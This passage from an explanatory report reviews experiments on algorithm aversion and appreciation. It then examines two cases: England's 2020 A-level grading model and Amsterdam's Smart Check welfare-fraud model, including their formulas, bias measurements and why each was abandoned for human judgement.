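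This lets organisations keep an algorithm that staff dislike, but the result can closely resemble nominal human review. If a benefits agency let caseworkers move a risk score by two points, they could change the outcome only for people within two points of the cut-off. For everyone else, they would be signing off on the model's decision. A tight limit does help an auditor, who can rerun the model and know that every final score is within two points of its output. If caseworkers could adjust scores freely, the auditor would need a record of the model's score and the final score for every case.

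### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion in a series of experiments on advice. They measured how far people moved towards advice after making a first guess:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a person weighs 183 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and the final guess is 174. The guess moved 9 of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, so the weight on advice is 45%.

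That was the average in the photograph experiment when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When the same number was labelled as the average guess of other people, participants gave it a weight of 30%. Participants also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's when they forecast pop songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result for attraction, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

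Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from the 2015 experiments. Among participants who had seen no results, 88% chose the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Logg and colleagues note that this fits the earlier work, where people who had not watched the model mostly preferred it or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after people saw the model make mistakes, and was stronger when the alternative was their own judgement.

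Whether people reject an algorithm therefore depends a great deal on whether they see its mistakes. A credit model's wrongful refusals mostly stay hidden, but a student who gets a lower grade than expected can complain the same day. This may be part of why the public turned so quickly against England's exam grading model in 2020.

Professional experience can also make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals discounted advice from every source, including the algorithm, and when the advice came from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. If the officials who decide whether an agency keeps a model are similarly confident in their own judgment, they could be more averse to algorithms than the participants in most experiments.

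### What the wider evidence adds

Two 2025 meta-analyses pooled the results of many experiments to try to explain why the findings conflict. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and that the task did not require attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, they favoured people.

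The average preference for AI was 0.27 standard deviations, and the average preference for people was 0.50. A preference of 0.50 means that if one person rated a human decision-maker and another rated an AI, the human would get the higher rating about 64% of the time, assuming ratings follow a normal curve. So aversion is common but far from universal, even in the settings that favour it.

*How we really judge AI* (2025), MIT's account of this work, lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where they resist it. Welfare-fraud screening is hard to place, because an agency may see it as sorting a large dataset while the claimant under investigation sees it as a judgement about one household.

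Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a slight average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance depends on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Such an average is little help in predicting what a particular agency will do.

Experiments with language models suggest that attitudes have shifted towards AI, at least for advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used moral dilemmas that readers had sent to a newspaper columnist. Asked in advance, 72.6% of participants preferred a human expert to an AI. Among those who read both the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, 53.2% preferred the columnist's when the advice was labelled and 46.3% when it was not. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2%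 is hard to interpret, because the question changed from whose advice people would like to which advice was more useful. The labelled and unlabelled groups answered the same question, so the labels account for about seven points, a much smaller aversion than the advance answers suggest.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) comes closer to the 2015 design, because participants received feedback on whether the advice was good. In one experiment, participants relied on a language model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial, and their reliance then followed the quality of the advice. In a separate experiment, reliance fell to 21%, about the level of chance, when the model was consistently unhelpful and people were already confident of their own answer. Reliance on human advisers did not follow quality in the same way. As in 2015, people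 judged machines by a different standard, but they were more persuaded by a language model with a mixed record than by a helpful human.

People who like AI advice don't always act on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than human advisers, but the amounts they gave to charity did not differ. Qin and colleagues also found a stronger preference for AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A poll showing that people favour an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that staff will use it.

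### Having to answer for the choice

Participants in the forecasting experiments didn't have to defend their choice to a boss, a court or a newspaper. Dietvorst and colleagues asked them why they chose the model's forecasts or their own, but only afterwards. So these experiments can't show what people do when they expect to have to justify using an algorithm.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed research on accountability, distinguish answering for the process from answering for the outcome. People who answer for the process must show that they reached a decision sensibly, rather than being judged on how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly under certain conditions, such as when they know in advance that they must justify their process to an audience whose views they don't know.

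The bonuses in the 2015 experiments were a mild form of outcome accountability, in which people who predicted badly lost money instead of being blamed, and they did not eliminate aversion. One experiment varied the bonus rule for 206 people who had seen both the model's predictions and their own. Participants who earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the true value chose the model less often than those paid according to their average error. The easier target made them more confident in themselves.

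Studies conflict on whether people blame professionals more for relying on algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. But in the experiments on medical liability, mock jurors holding doctors to account for a patient's injury did not punish them for following AI advice, and were often harder on doctors who overruled it. These studies differ too much in setting and date to show which reaction is more common.

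A manager may abandon a better model if its mistakes bring more blame than staff mistakes do. If staff would make 100 bad decisions a year and the model would make 80, the manager faces less blame with the model as long as each mistake brings the same blame. If each of the model's mistakes brings 1.25 times as much blame, the total is the same either way, because 80 × 1.25 = 100. Above that, dropping the model becomes a defensive decision that protects the manager from blame but adds 20 bad decisions a year.

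In the 2015 admissions task, people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's. If blame is proportional to the size of the error, a manager trying to avoid blame would drop such a model once its mistakes drew roughly 1.15 to 1.3 times as much blame as human mistakes of the same size. In the airline task, the ratio would have to be nearly two. The experiments measured confidence and choices, not blame, so they can't show whether real overseers face these ratios.

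Process accountability could instead push the manager toward the model. A manager who has tested the model and the staff on the same past cases can show why the model was the reasonable choice, even after a bad result. In its model-risk guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks for this sort of evidence about models, but not about staff.

### Whether reasons make people more willing

If opacity makes people reject algorithms, requiring explanations could keep algorithms in use. Bohlen and colleagues tested a version of this by showing half of their participants charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions, such as how predicted rentals rose with temperature. Among those then given a choice, 63.9% of people who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not.

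The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 97 people in one group and 83 in the other, the usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. The charts also described the model in general and appeared only once, before people knew they would have to choose. A refusal letter gives reasons for a single decision, and people may find those reasons easier to follow.

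Other experiments have produced mixed results on how much explanations help. Bohlen and colleagues cite one by Yeomans and colleagues in which people accepted algorithms more when they understood the reasoning, and another by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were no more likely to follow a simple, readable model than an opaque one. *Understanding the Impact of AI Doctors’ Information Quality* describes an experiment in which explanations of four or five lines persuaded people more than explanations of about one line. Persuasive explanations can also weaken oversight, if a caseworker accepts a wrong score because the text beside it is long and fluent.

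Giving reasons can also expose mistakes, as Sayers's refusal letter did. If a model had made that error, the letter would have shown the applicant, and perhaps the press, an algorithm failing in an obvious way. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a transparent model might put people off if they could see that it was bound to err.

Explanations can also cover whether the system improves. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven experiments and found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that software, unlike a person, can't learn from mistakes. Telling them that an algorithm can learn reduced the aversion. But if a model keeps learning, its decisions could become harder to audit unless the organisation stores each version.

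Most of these experiments gave explanations to the people who would use the model's advice. When the law requires reasons, organisations usually have to give them to the applicant or a regulator, neither of whom chooses whether the organisation keeps the model. Reasons could still affect that choice indirectly, by reducing complaints or by giving managers something to show a critic.

### From small bonuses to organisations

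The stakes in these experiments were small. In the first 2015 experiment, betting on their own predictions instead of the model's cost participants an average of 40 cents. A bank that drops a good credit model could lose millions of dollars, and it has analysts who compare the model with its staff over thousands of loans. It should therefore be less likely than the participants to abandon a model after seeing 15 imperfect predictions.

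Other features of organisations could make aversion worse. An organisation's mistakes can reach newspapers, the officials who decide whether to use a model may face no penalty when staff do worse than it would, and the employees whose judgement it would replace may influence the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, of whom 31% used algorithms to make predictions, and a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use them for forecasting. But a firm may lack the data or the money, so non-use alone doesn't establish aversion.

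When an organisation returns a decision to people, the timing and the rules it faces can help distinguish algorithm aversion from an attempt to escape a legal duty.

| Evidence | If aversion drove the switch | If a legal duty drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after people saw conspicuous mistakes | Around the time the duty took effect |
| The duty covers staff equally | The organisation may switch anyway | Switching brings no relief |
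| Staff could adjust the model's output | Often enough to keep the model | Enough only if it ends the duty |

The two causes can also work together. A law that makes an agency publish its model's error rates puts the public in roughly the position of the participants who watched the model's predictions. If the law doesn't require the same figures for caseworkers, people will see only the model's mistakes. An agency that then drops the model may be reacting to public distrust that the one-sided disclosure helped cause. Publishing error rates for both would at least let people compare them, although many participants in the 2015 experiments saw the model outperform them and still bet on their own predictions.

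## England's 2020 exam grades: from a published model to teachers' judgement

In August 2020, pupils in England received A-level grades set largely by a statistical model. Four days later Ofqual, England's exam regulator, abandoned the model and gave pupils the grades their teachers had proposed. Ofqual held both sets of grades for every pupil, which allows an unusually direct comparison between the model and the teachers whose judgement replaced it.

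### Why England needed a substitute for exams

Pupils in England normally sit GCSE exams at 16 and A levels at 18, and universities choose applicants largely on their A-level grades. On 18 March 2020, as schools closed because of Covid-19, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual had advised holding them with pupils spaced apart. According to its chair, Roger Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, ministers thought this unworkable because pupils had lost schooling and parents might refuse to send them in.

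Williamson told Ofqual to build grades from teachers' assessments and to stop results rising far above the previous year's. Ofqual's officials had already warned ministers that a fair adjustment would be "challenging, if not impossible", according to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), a transcript of MPs questioning the regulator. But without adjustment, teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries graded A or A* from 25.2% to 37.7% in one year, and some schools were more generous than others.

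### How the model set grades

For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of their pupils. For most classes, the model used only the ranking. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers are better at judging which of two pupils is stronger than at predicting either pupil's grade.

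The model forecast what share of a class would reach each grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached that grade in the subject. The model uses the grades of pupils across the country with similar earlier exam results to forecast this share for the school's past pupils (*p*) and for the current class (*q*). The difference between the two shows whether this year's class is stronger. The term *r* is the share of pupils whose earlier results are on file, either among past pupils or in the current class, whichever is lower.

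Suppose ten pupils at a school take A-level history. Over the previous three years, 30 pupils took it and got three As, nine Bs, twelve Cs and six Ds. Earlier results are available for 90% of the pupils in each group. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Grade or better | Past results, *c* | Forecast for past pupils, *p* | Forecast for this class, *q* | Model's share, *P* | Pupils out of ten |
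|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 5% | 2.7% | 0 |
| A | 10% | 10% | 15% | 14.5% | 1 |
| B | 40% | 35% | 45% | 49% | 5 |
| C | 80% | 75% | 83% | 87.2% | 9 |

The top-ranked pupil gets an A, the next four get Bs, the next four get Cs and the last gets a D. The teachers had proposed one A*, one A, four Bs and four Cs, so the pupils ranked first, second, sixth and tenth each drop a grade.

The top pupil in a class could have outstanding GCSEs and still miss the A*. In Ofqual's worked example, pupils in the top tenth for earlier results had a 36% chance of an A*. In a class of ten, one such pupil raises the class's forecast share of A*s by less than four percentage points. That is about a third of one A* grade, which rounds to none. The pupil ranked tenth gets a D mainly because a fifth of earlier pupils did.

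Ofqual then spread pupils along a scale of notional marks and shifted the grade boundaries nationally, so that each subject's results roughly matched a national forecast. The pupil ranked second was at the top of the Bs and would have been among the first to get an A if the boundary fell.

Forecasts for very small groups mean little, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades there. It measured size by a type of average (the harmonic mean) of this year's entry and the total past entry:

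size = 1 / (0.5/*n*now + 0.5/*n*past)

Teachers' grades had full weight at a calculated size of 5 or below and none at 15 or above. The history class has a calculated size of 15, so its teachers' grades get no weight. A class of six with 18 past pupils has a calculated size of 9, so its teachers' grades get 60% of the weight.

### From results day to withdrawal

Scotland dropped a similar model on 11 August after a public outcry. In response, Williamson promised that English pupils could appeal using the results of mock exams they had sat before schools closed. The day before results came out, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) stressed that every grade rested wholly or partly on teachers' judgement. This mattered legally because the EU's restrictions on solely automated decisions still applied in the UK.

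Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers had proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Some pupils lost university places. Pupils demonstrated in London, and one prepared a court challenge with the legal campaign group Foxglove.

On Saturday 15 August Ofqual published rules for the mock-exam appeals, which Taylor says Ofqual had agreed with Williamson's office. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m. and withdrew the rules. Taylor told the Education Committee that the board expected Williamson's version to give 85% to 90% of pupils their teachers' grades, leaving out those with no usable mock results. By Sunday night the board had decided to use teachers' grades for everyone.

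Ofqual announced the decision on 17 August. Under the new rule, set out in *Coronavirus (COVID-19): cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020), pupils got their teachers' grade unless the model's was higher. GCSE results followed the same rule later that week. Williamson (2020) said in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that the model had produced more unfairness than appeals could fix. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned.

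Public anger over the results was the immediate cause of this return to teachers' judgement. No duty to explain or audit algorithms caused it. Ofqual did have a legal duty to award grades that command public confidence, but that duty applied to teachers' grades as much as to the model's.

### Which schools gained

The table shows the share of A-level entries graded A or A* (from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020) and how often the model lowered a teacher's grade. Independent schools charge fees, and academies are state schools that local councils don't run.

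| School type | Exams, 2019 | Model, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 | Grades the model lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 33.8% |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% | 39.1% |
| Academy | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% | 41.2% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 39.8% |
| Further education college | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% | 45.6% |

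Critics were right that the model helped independent schools. The share of top grades at these schools rose by more than five percentage points, while the share at sixth-form colleges barely changed. The exception for small classes explains much of this. About 8% of independent schools' entries were in groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual knew about the problem beforehand and found no solution.

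Teachers' grades did not clearly help comprehensives catch up. The gap between independent schools and comprehensives was 23.8 points in 2019, 26.6 under the model and 27.7 in the final grades. But the impact ratio, the comprehensives' rate divided by the independent schools', was 0.45 both in 2019 and under the model, and rose to 0.54 in the final grades. Taylor told MPs that the model had reduced independent schools' advantage compared with unadjusted grades. That is true of the gap in points but false of the ratio.

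### Auditing the model

Ofqual's technical report runs to more than 300 pages, and a reader could use its formulas to work out the history class's grades by hand. Ofqual tested about a dozen models on 2019 data and chose the one that predicted best. In 51 of the 55 A levels Ofqual tested, that model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result. These figures exclude schools with fewer than ten entries. Exact matches were much less common, and one MP pointed out that in some subjects the model got fewer than half of the grades exactly right.

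Ofqual was reassured by research on ordinary marking, which found that a senior examiner would often have given a script a different grade. The comparison is too favourable to the model, because Ofqual's accuracy figures assume that teachers rank their pupils correctly. The ranking was also the one part of the model that an outsider could not check. Anyone could see that a pupil got a C because the teacher had ranked them sixth, but not why the teacher had ranked them below the fifth pupil.

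Testing before results day also showed that the model gave strong pupils grades that were too low at schools with weak past results. Ofqual estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of those grades to change, so it relied on schools to appeal.

MPs also asked about poorer pupils. The share of pupils from lower socioeconomic groups getting grade C or above was 10.4 percentage points lower under the model than under their teachers' grades, compared with 8.3 points lower for higher groups. Ofqual answered that gaps between groups in the model's grades were no wider than in earlier years. Both can be true if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils around grade C.

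### Auditing the teachers

Teachers graded pupils in about 140,000 combinations of school and subject at A level and GCSE, each with its own evidence and way of weighing it. In its guidance, Ofqual asked schools to judge pupils on mock exams, classwork and homework, and each head signed a declaration. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools wrongly believed that they could not propose an A* if no earlier pupil had earned one, so in effect they applied a crude version of the model by hand. Pupils with the same grade may therefore have met different standards, and the grade doesn't show which one a pupil met.

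An auditor can easily see that teachers were generous nationally, but identifying the generous schools is harder. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a rise in top grades from 25% to 38% takes about 200 pupils in each year. Schools enter an average of about 15 pupils per A-level subject, so, as with a single loan officer, one year's decisions are far too few to detect such a rise.

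The best direct test of the two methods uses the National Reference Test, a short English and maths test that a sample of pupils sits some months before GCSEs. Ofqual checked how often the test and the GCSE put a pupil on the same side of a grade boundary. For grade 7 in English, they agreed for 84.1% of pupils in 2019, 83.8% under the model's 2020 grades and 81.3% under the final grades. At the other boundaries Ofqual checked, the differences between the two sets of 2020 grades were not statistically significant. The model was therefore slightly more accurate at best, as might be expected, since it used the same teachers' rankings of pupils.

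Ofqual found no evidence that either set of grades systematically disadvantaged poorer pupils or groups protected by equality law. However, Gill Wyness, an economist at University College London, found in 2016 that only 16% of university applicants achieved the A-level grades their teachers had predicted. Three-quarters did worse than predicted, but among high achievers, poorer pupils were more likely than richer ones to receive predictions that were too low. Teachers make those predictions to support university applications, so they may be more optimistic than the grades schools submitted in 2020.

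### What a pupil could say in reply

Taylor gave MPs an example that shows why pupils rejected the model. Suppose 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would slip up in the exam and get a B. Without an exam, the model had to choose which 200 would get a B, using their teachers' rankings and their schools' history. Each of those 200 could reasonably say they were an A-grade pupil who had done nothing wrong. Teachers would give all 1,000 an A, which is kinder to each pupil but produces about 200 more As than exams would.

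Teachers also knew things that the model could not directly take into account, such as that a pupil had caught up after an illness. For the history class, that knowledge could affect the model's result only if it changed the pupil's rank.

The switch did little for pupils who thought their teachers had marked them too low. They could appeal on grounds such as bias or discrimination, but not because they disagreed with the teacher's judgement, and some schools refused to discuss the grade. One MP said complaints about the consequences of the switch now far outnumbered those about the original A-level results. Taylor explained that with no exam script, nobody had independent evidence to settle a dispute over a teacher's grade. The same lack of evidence had made the model's grades hard to challenge.

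### Whether publication made the model easier to reject

Critics got the figures on private schools and small classes from the technical report, and every pupil whose teachers had proposed a higher grade had an obvious reason to complain. Once the model was gone, there was no similar benchmark for identifying teachers' mistakes. The reaction against the model resembles the aversion that people in experiments showed after watching an algorithm make errors.

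But Ofqual held back the model's exact formulas and its definition of a small class until results day, describing the approach only in general terms before then. In July the Education Committee had asked it to publish the model in time for outside scrutiny. Ofqual explained in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that some schools could otherwise have worked out their results early. The Royal Statistical Society blamed the lack of transparency for much of the distress, according to Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*. The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed in part, finding in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that too few outside experts had tested the methods and that more public discussion of their limits might have helped.

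All four UK nations published technical details on results day and then abandoned their models, so there is no case of earlier publication to compare them with. Taylor thought that even a better algorithm would have been rejected. A simpler explanation for the reversals is that switching to teachers' grades had almost no downside for that year's pupils. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, so 39% of A-level grades went up and none went down. The switch caused problems for universities with too many qualified applicants and for later pupils competing against inflated grades.

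The Office for Statistics Regulation also feared that public bodies would avoid useful models. As evidence, it cited Williamson's promise for 2021: "This year, we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." That promise shows the move away from algorithms extending to the next year's grades, but not to other agencies.

### The second year of teachers' grades and the return of exams

Schools graded pupils again in 2021, with no statistical adjustment. This time they had to keep the work behind each grade, exam boards checked samples from about one school in five, and pupils could appeal. These checks made teachers' grades easier to audit than in 2020, but they did not hold results down. The share of A-level entries in England graded A or A* reached 44%, with about 70% at independent schools and 39% at comprehensives.

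Exams returned in 2022. Ofqual set grade boundaries so that results fell roughly midway between those of 2019 and 2021, and in 2023 it brought results back close to the 2019 level. The share of top grades at A level fell to about 36% in 2022 and under 27% in 2023. Statistics still play a large part, because exam boards use national forecasts from pupils' earlier results to help set the boundaries, much as the 2020 model did in its last step. But each pupil now has a marked script, which a school can ask the exam board to review.

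## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the return to caseworkers

Amsterdam's city government spent four years on a model to pick out welfare applications that needed checking for fraud or mistakes. It also tested the caseworkers who normally made this choice and found that they were biased too. In 2023 it tried the model on real applicants for a few months, could not rule out discrimination, and left the choice to the caseworkers.

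### After the childcare-benefits scandal

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the government had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

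*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo et al., 2025) describes the history that shaped Amsterdam's project. The article came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Until 2007, Amsterdam sent staff to the home of every welfare applicant, and it once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In Rotterdam, officials admitted that they had never tested their fraud model for bias against vulnerable groups.

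When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt more than catching fraudsters, since recipients must repay any overpayment. Officials forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

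### How Smart Check scored an application

The city called its model Smart Check and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

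The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine because people can see what each input does to the score. Training produces a large number of tiny rules. Each rule looks at one input and corrects a little of the error that the earlier rules left. The software then adds up all the rules for an input to make a single curve, which gives the amount to add to the total for any value of that input. The whole model is a sum:

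*z* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

*b* is a starting value, *x*₁ to *x*₁₅ are the facts about the applicant, and each *f* is the curve for one of those facts. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, and these terms are harder to read. The score is then 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which is always between 0 and 1. The table shows invented contributions for one applicant.

| Term | Contribution to *z* |
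|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.40 |
| Earlier benefit claims | +0.35 |
| Number of addresses on file | +0.25 |
| Assets | +0.20 |
| Income | −0.10 |
| The other eleven inputs together | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.28 |

A total of 0.28 gives a score of 0.57, just over the cut-off. If the address history had added 0.15 instead of 0.25, the score would have been 0.54 and the applicant would not have been investigated. A caseworker could tell the applicant this, much as a lender can read reasons off a scorecard. But the curves don't show whether the number of addresses stands in for ethnic background, so the city also had to compare results across groups.

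The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also published an entry in the national register of algorithms. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision on the benefit. Staff had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the score too much.

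### Bias in the first version

The city defined fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To measure this, it ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be victims of such a mistake. Other definitions of fairness gave different pictures of the same model:

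| Measure, first version | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The measures disagree because 47% of the Dutch cases in the data deserved investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch cases, as the figures in the table imply. Given this difference, no model that ever flags people wrongly can equalise all four measures. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

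The 47% and 60% also depend on city staff's judgement of which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had found fault more readily with some groups, the model would have been trained on their biased judgements as if they were correct.

The city corrected the model by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data hold 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, and that 45 and 60 of them deserved investigation, an overall rate of 52.5%. Counting each of the 45 Western cases as 1.17 cases and each of the 60 non-Western ones as 0.875 brings both groups to about 52.5. The weights for cases that did not deserve investigation move in the opposite direction, so each group still counts as 100. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants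 as signs that a case deserves investigation.

After this step, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The 2023 pilot

Smart Check then scored nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and barely changed the chance that an investigation would find something.

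Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so a model trained on this data overstates the risk in ordinary applications. If 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation and they otherwise resemble the training cases, an applicant who scores 0.56 has about a 9% chance of deserving one. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

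Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project instead, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

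### Two accounts of how well it worked

According to the city's own project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check "appeared to perform better than the old method" and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the results on bias were inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Smart Check was biased and no more effective than caseworkers.

The two accounts of the model's performance can't both be right if they use the same baseline. If the city had previously run 100 investigations with 50 finding nothing, and the model led to 130 with 64 finding nothing, the number of people wrongly flagged would have gone up. The city may have used a different comparison period or measure, but its summary gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the aggregate results behind its analysis, so its account deserves more weight on this point. But Lighthouse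 relied on the city to run its tests, because the city could not legally share individual records, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

The pilot's design made it difficult to compare the model with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare. Guo and colleagues, however, write that a person reviewed each application at the same time. The register describes a person checking only after the model had flagged an application. If people checked only flagged applications, the pilot could show how often the model was wrong but not whether a caseworker would have done better with the same files.

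The reporters' and the city's accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. By the formula used earlier for loan officers, an examiner would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to detect that gap reliably, and the pilot would have had 800. Even with rates of 20% and 24.4%, the examiner would need about 1,400. The reporters may have correctly described the gap in the pilot, while the city was right that chance could have produced it.

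### How caseworkers choose

When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to selecting applications. Income-support staff process the form and documents, and can pass the application to enforcement staff when the information is incomplete or ambiguous. This leaves much to the individual caseworker's judgment, because caseworkers can disagree about whether a form is ambiguous.

The Smart Check team tested caseworkers' choices for bias and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals and men, even though it was trained on the caseworkers' own investigations. In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, which helped end Smart Check.

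Only some of the caseworkers' errors can be estimated. Suppose they send 7% of applications to investigators, the share Lighthouse Reports gives for welfare recipients in general. Of every 1,000 applications, they would send 70, and by Bodaar's figures more than 35 of those investigations would find nothing. Nobody normally investigates the other 930, so the number of problems that caseworkers miss is unknown. Lenders similarly don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

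### Who measures the caseworkers now

In October 2023, weeks before the project ended, Amsterdam's mayor and aldermen replied to a report on algorithms by the city's audit office. In their reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), they agreed that bias in human decisions is as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and perhaps harder. They promised clearer rules on bias tests for algorithms, executive approval for high-risk algorithms, and talks with the council on how to exclude bias when using algorithms, but no equivalent tests for staff.

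The council did ask about staff. That December it passed a motion that asked, among other things, how the welfare department prevents bias in handling applications. Groot Wassink's draft reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, concedes that the city can't prevent it, because everyone has biases. The draft lists several checks, most of which reveal little about who ends up under investigation:

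| Check on caseworkers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A second person reviews every decision on an application | A pattern across hundreds of decisions |
| A survey asks whether people feel properly treated | Discrimination, as the draft itself accepts |
| Staff log complaints about treatment (301 from 2021 to 2023) | The type of complaint, since staff don't sort them further |
| Staff don't ask about or record religion and origin | The data an auditor would need to compare groups |

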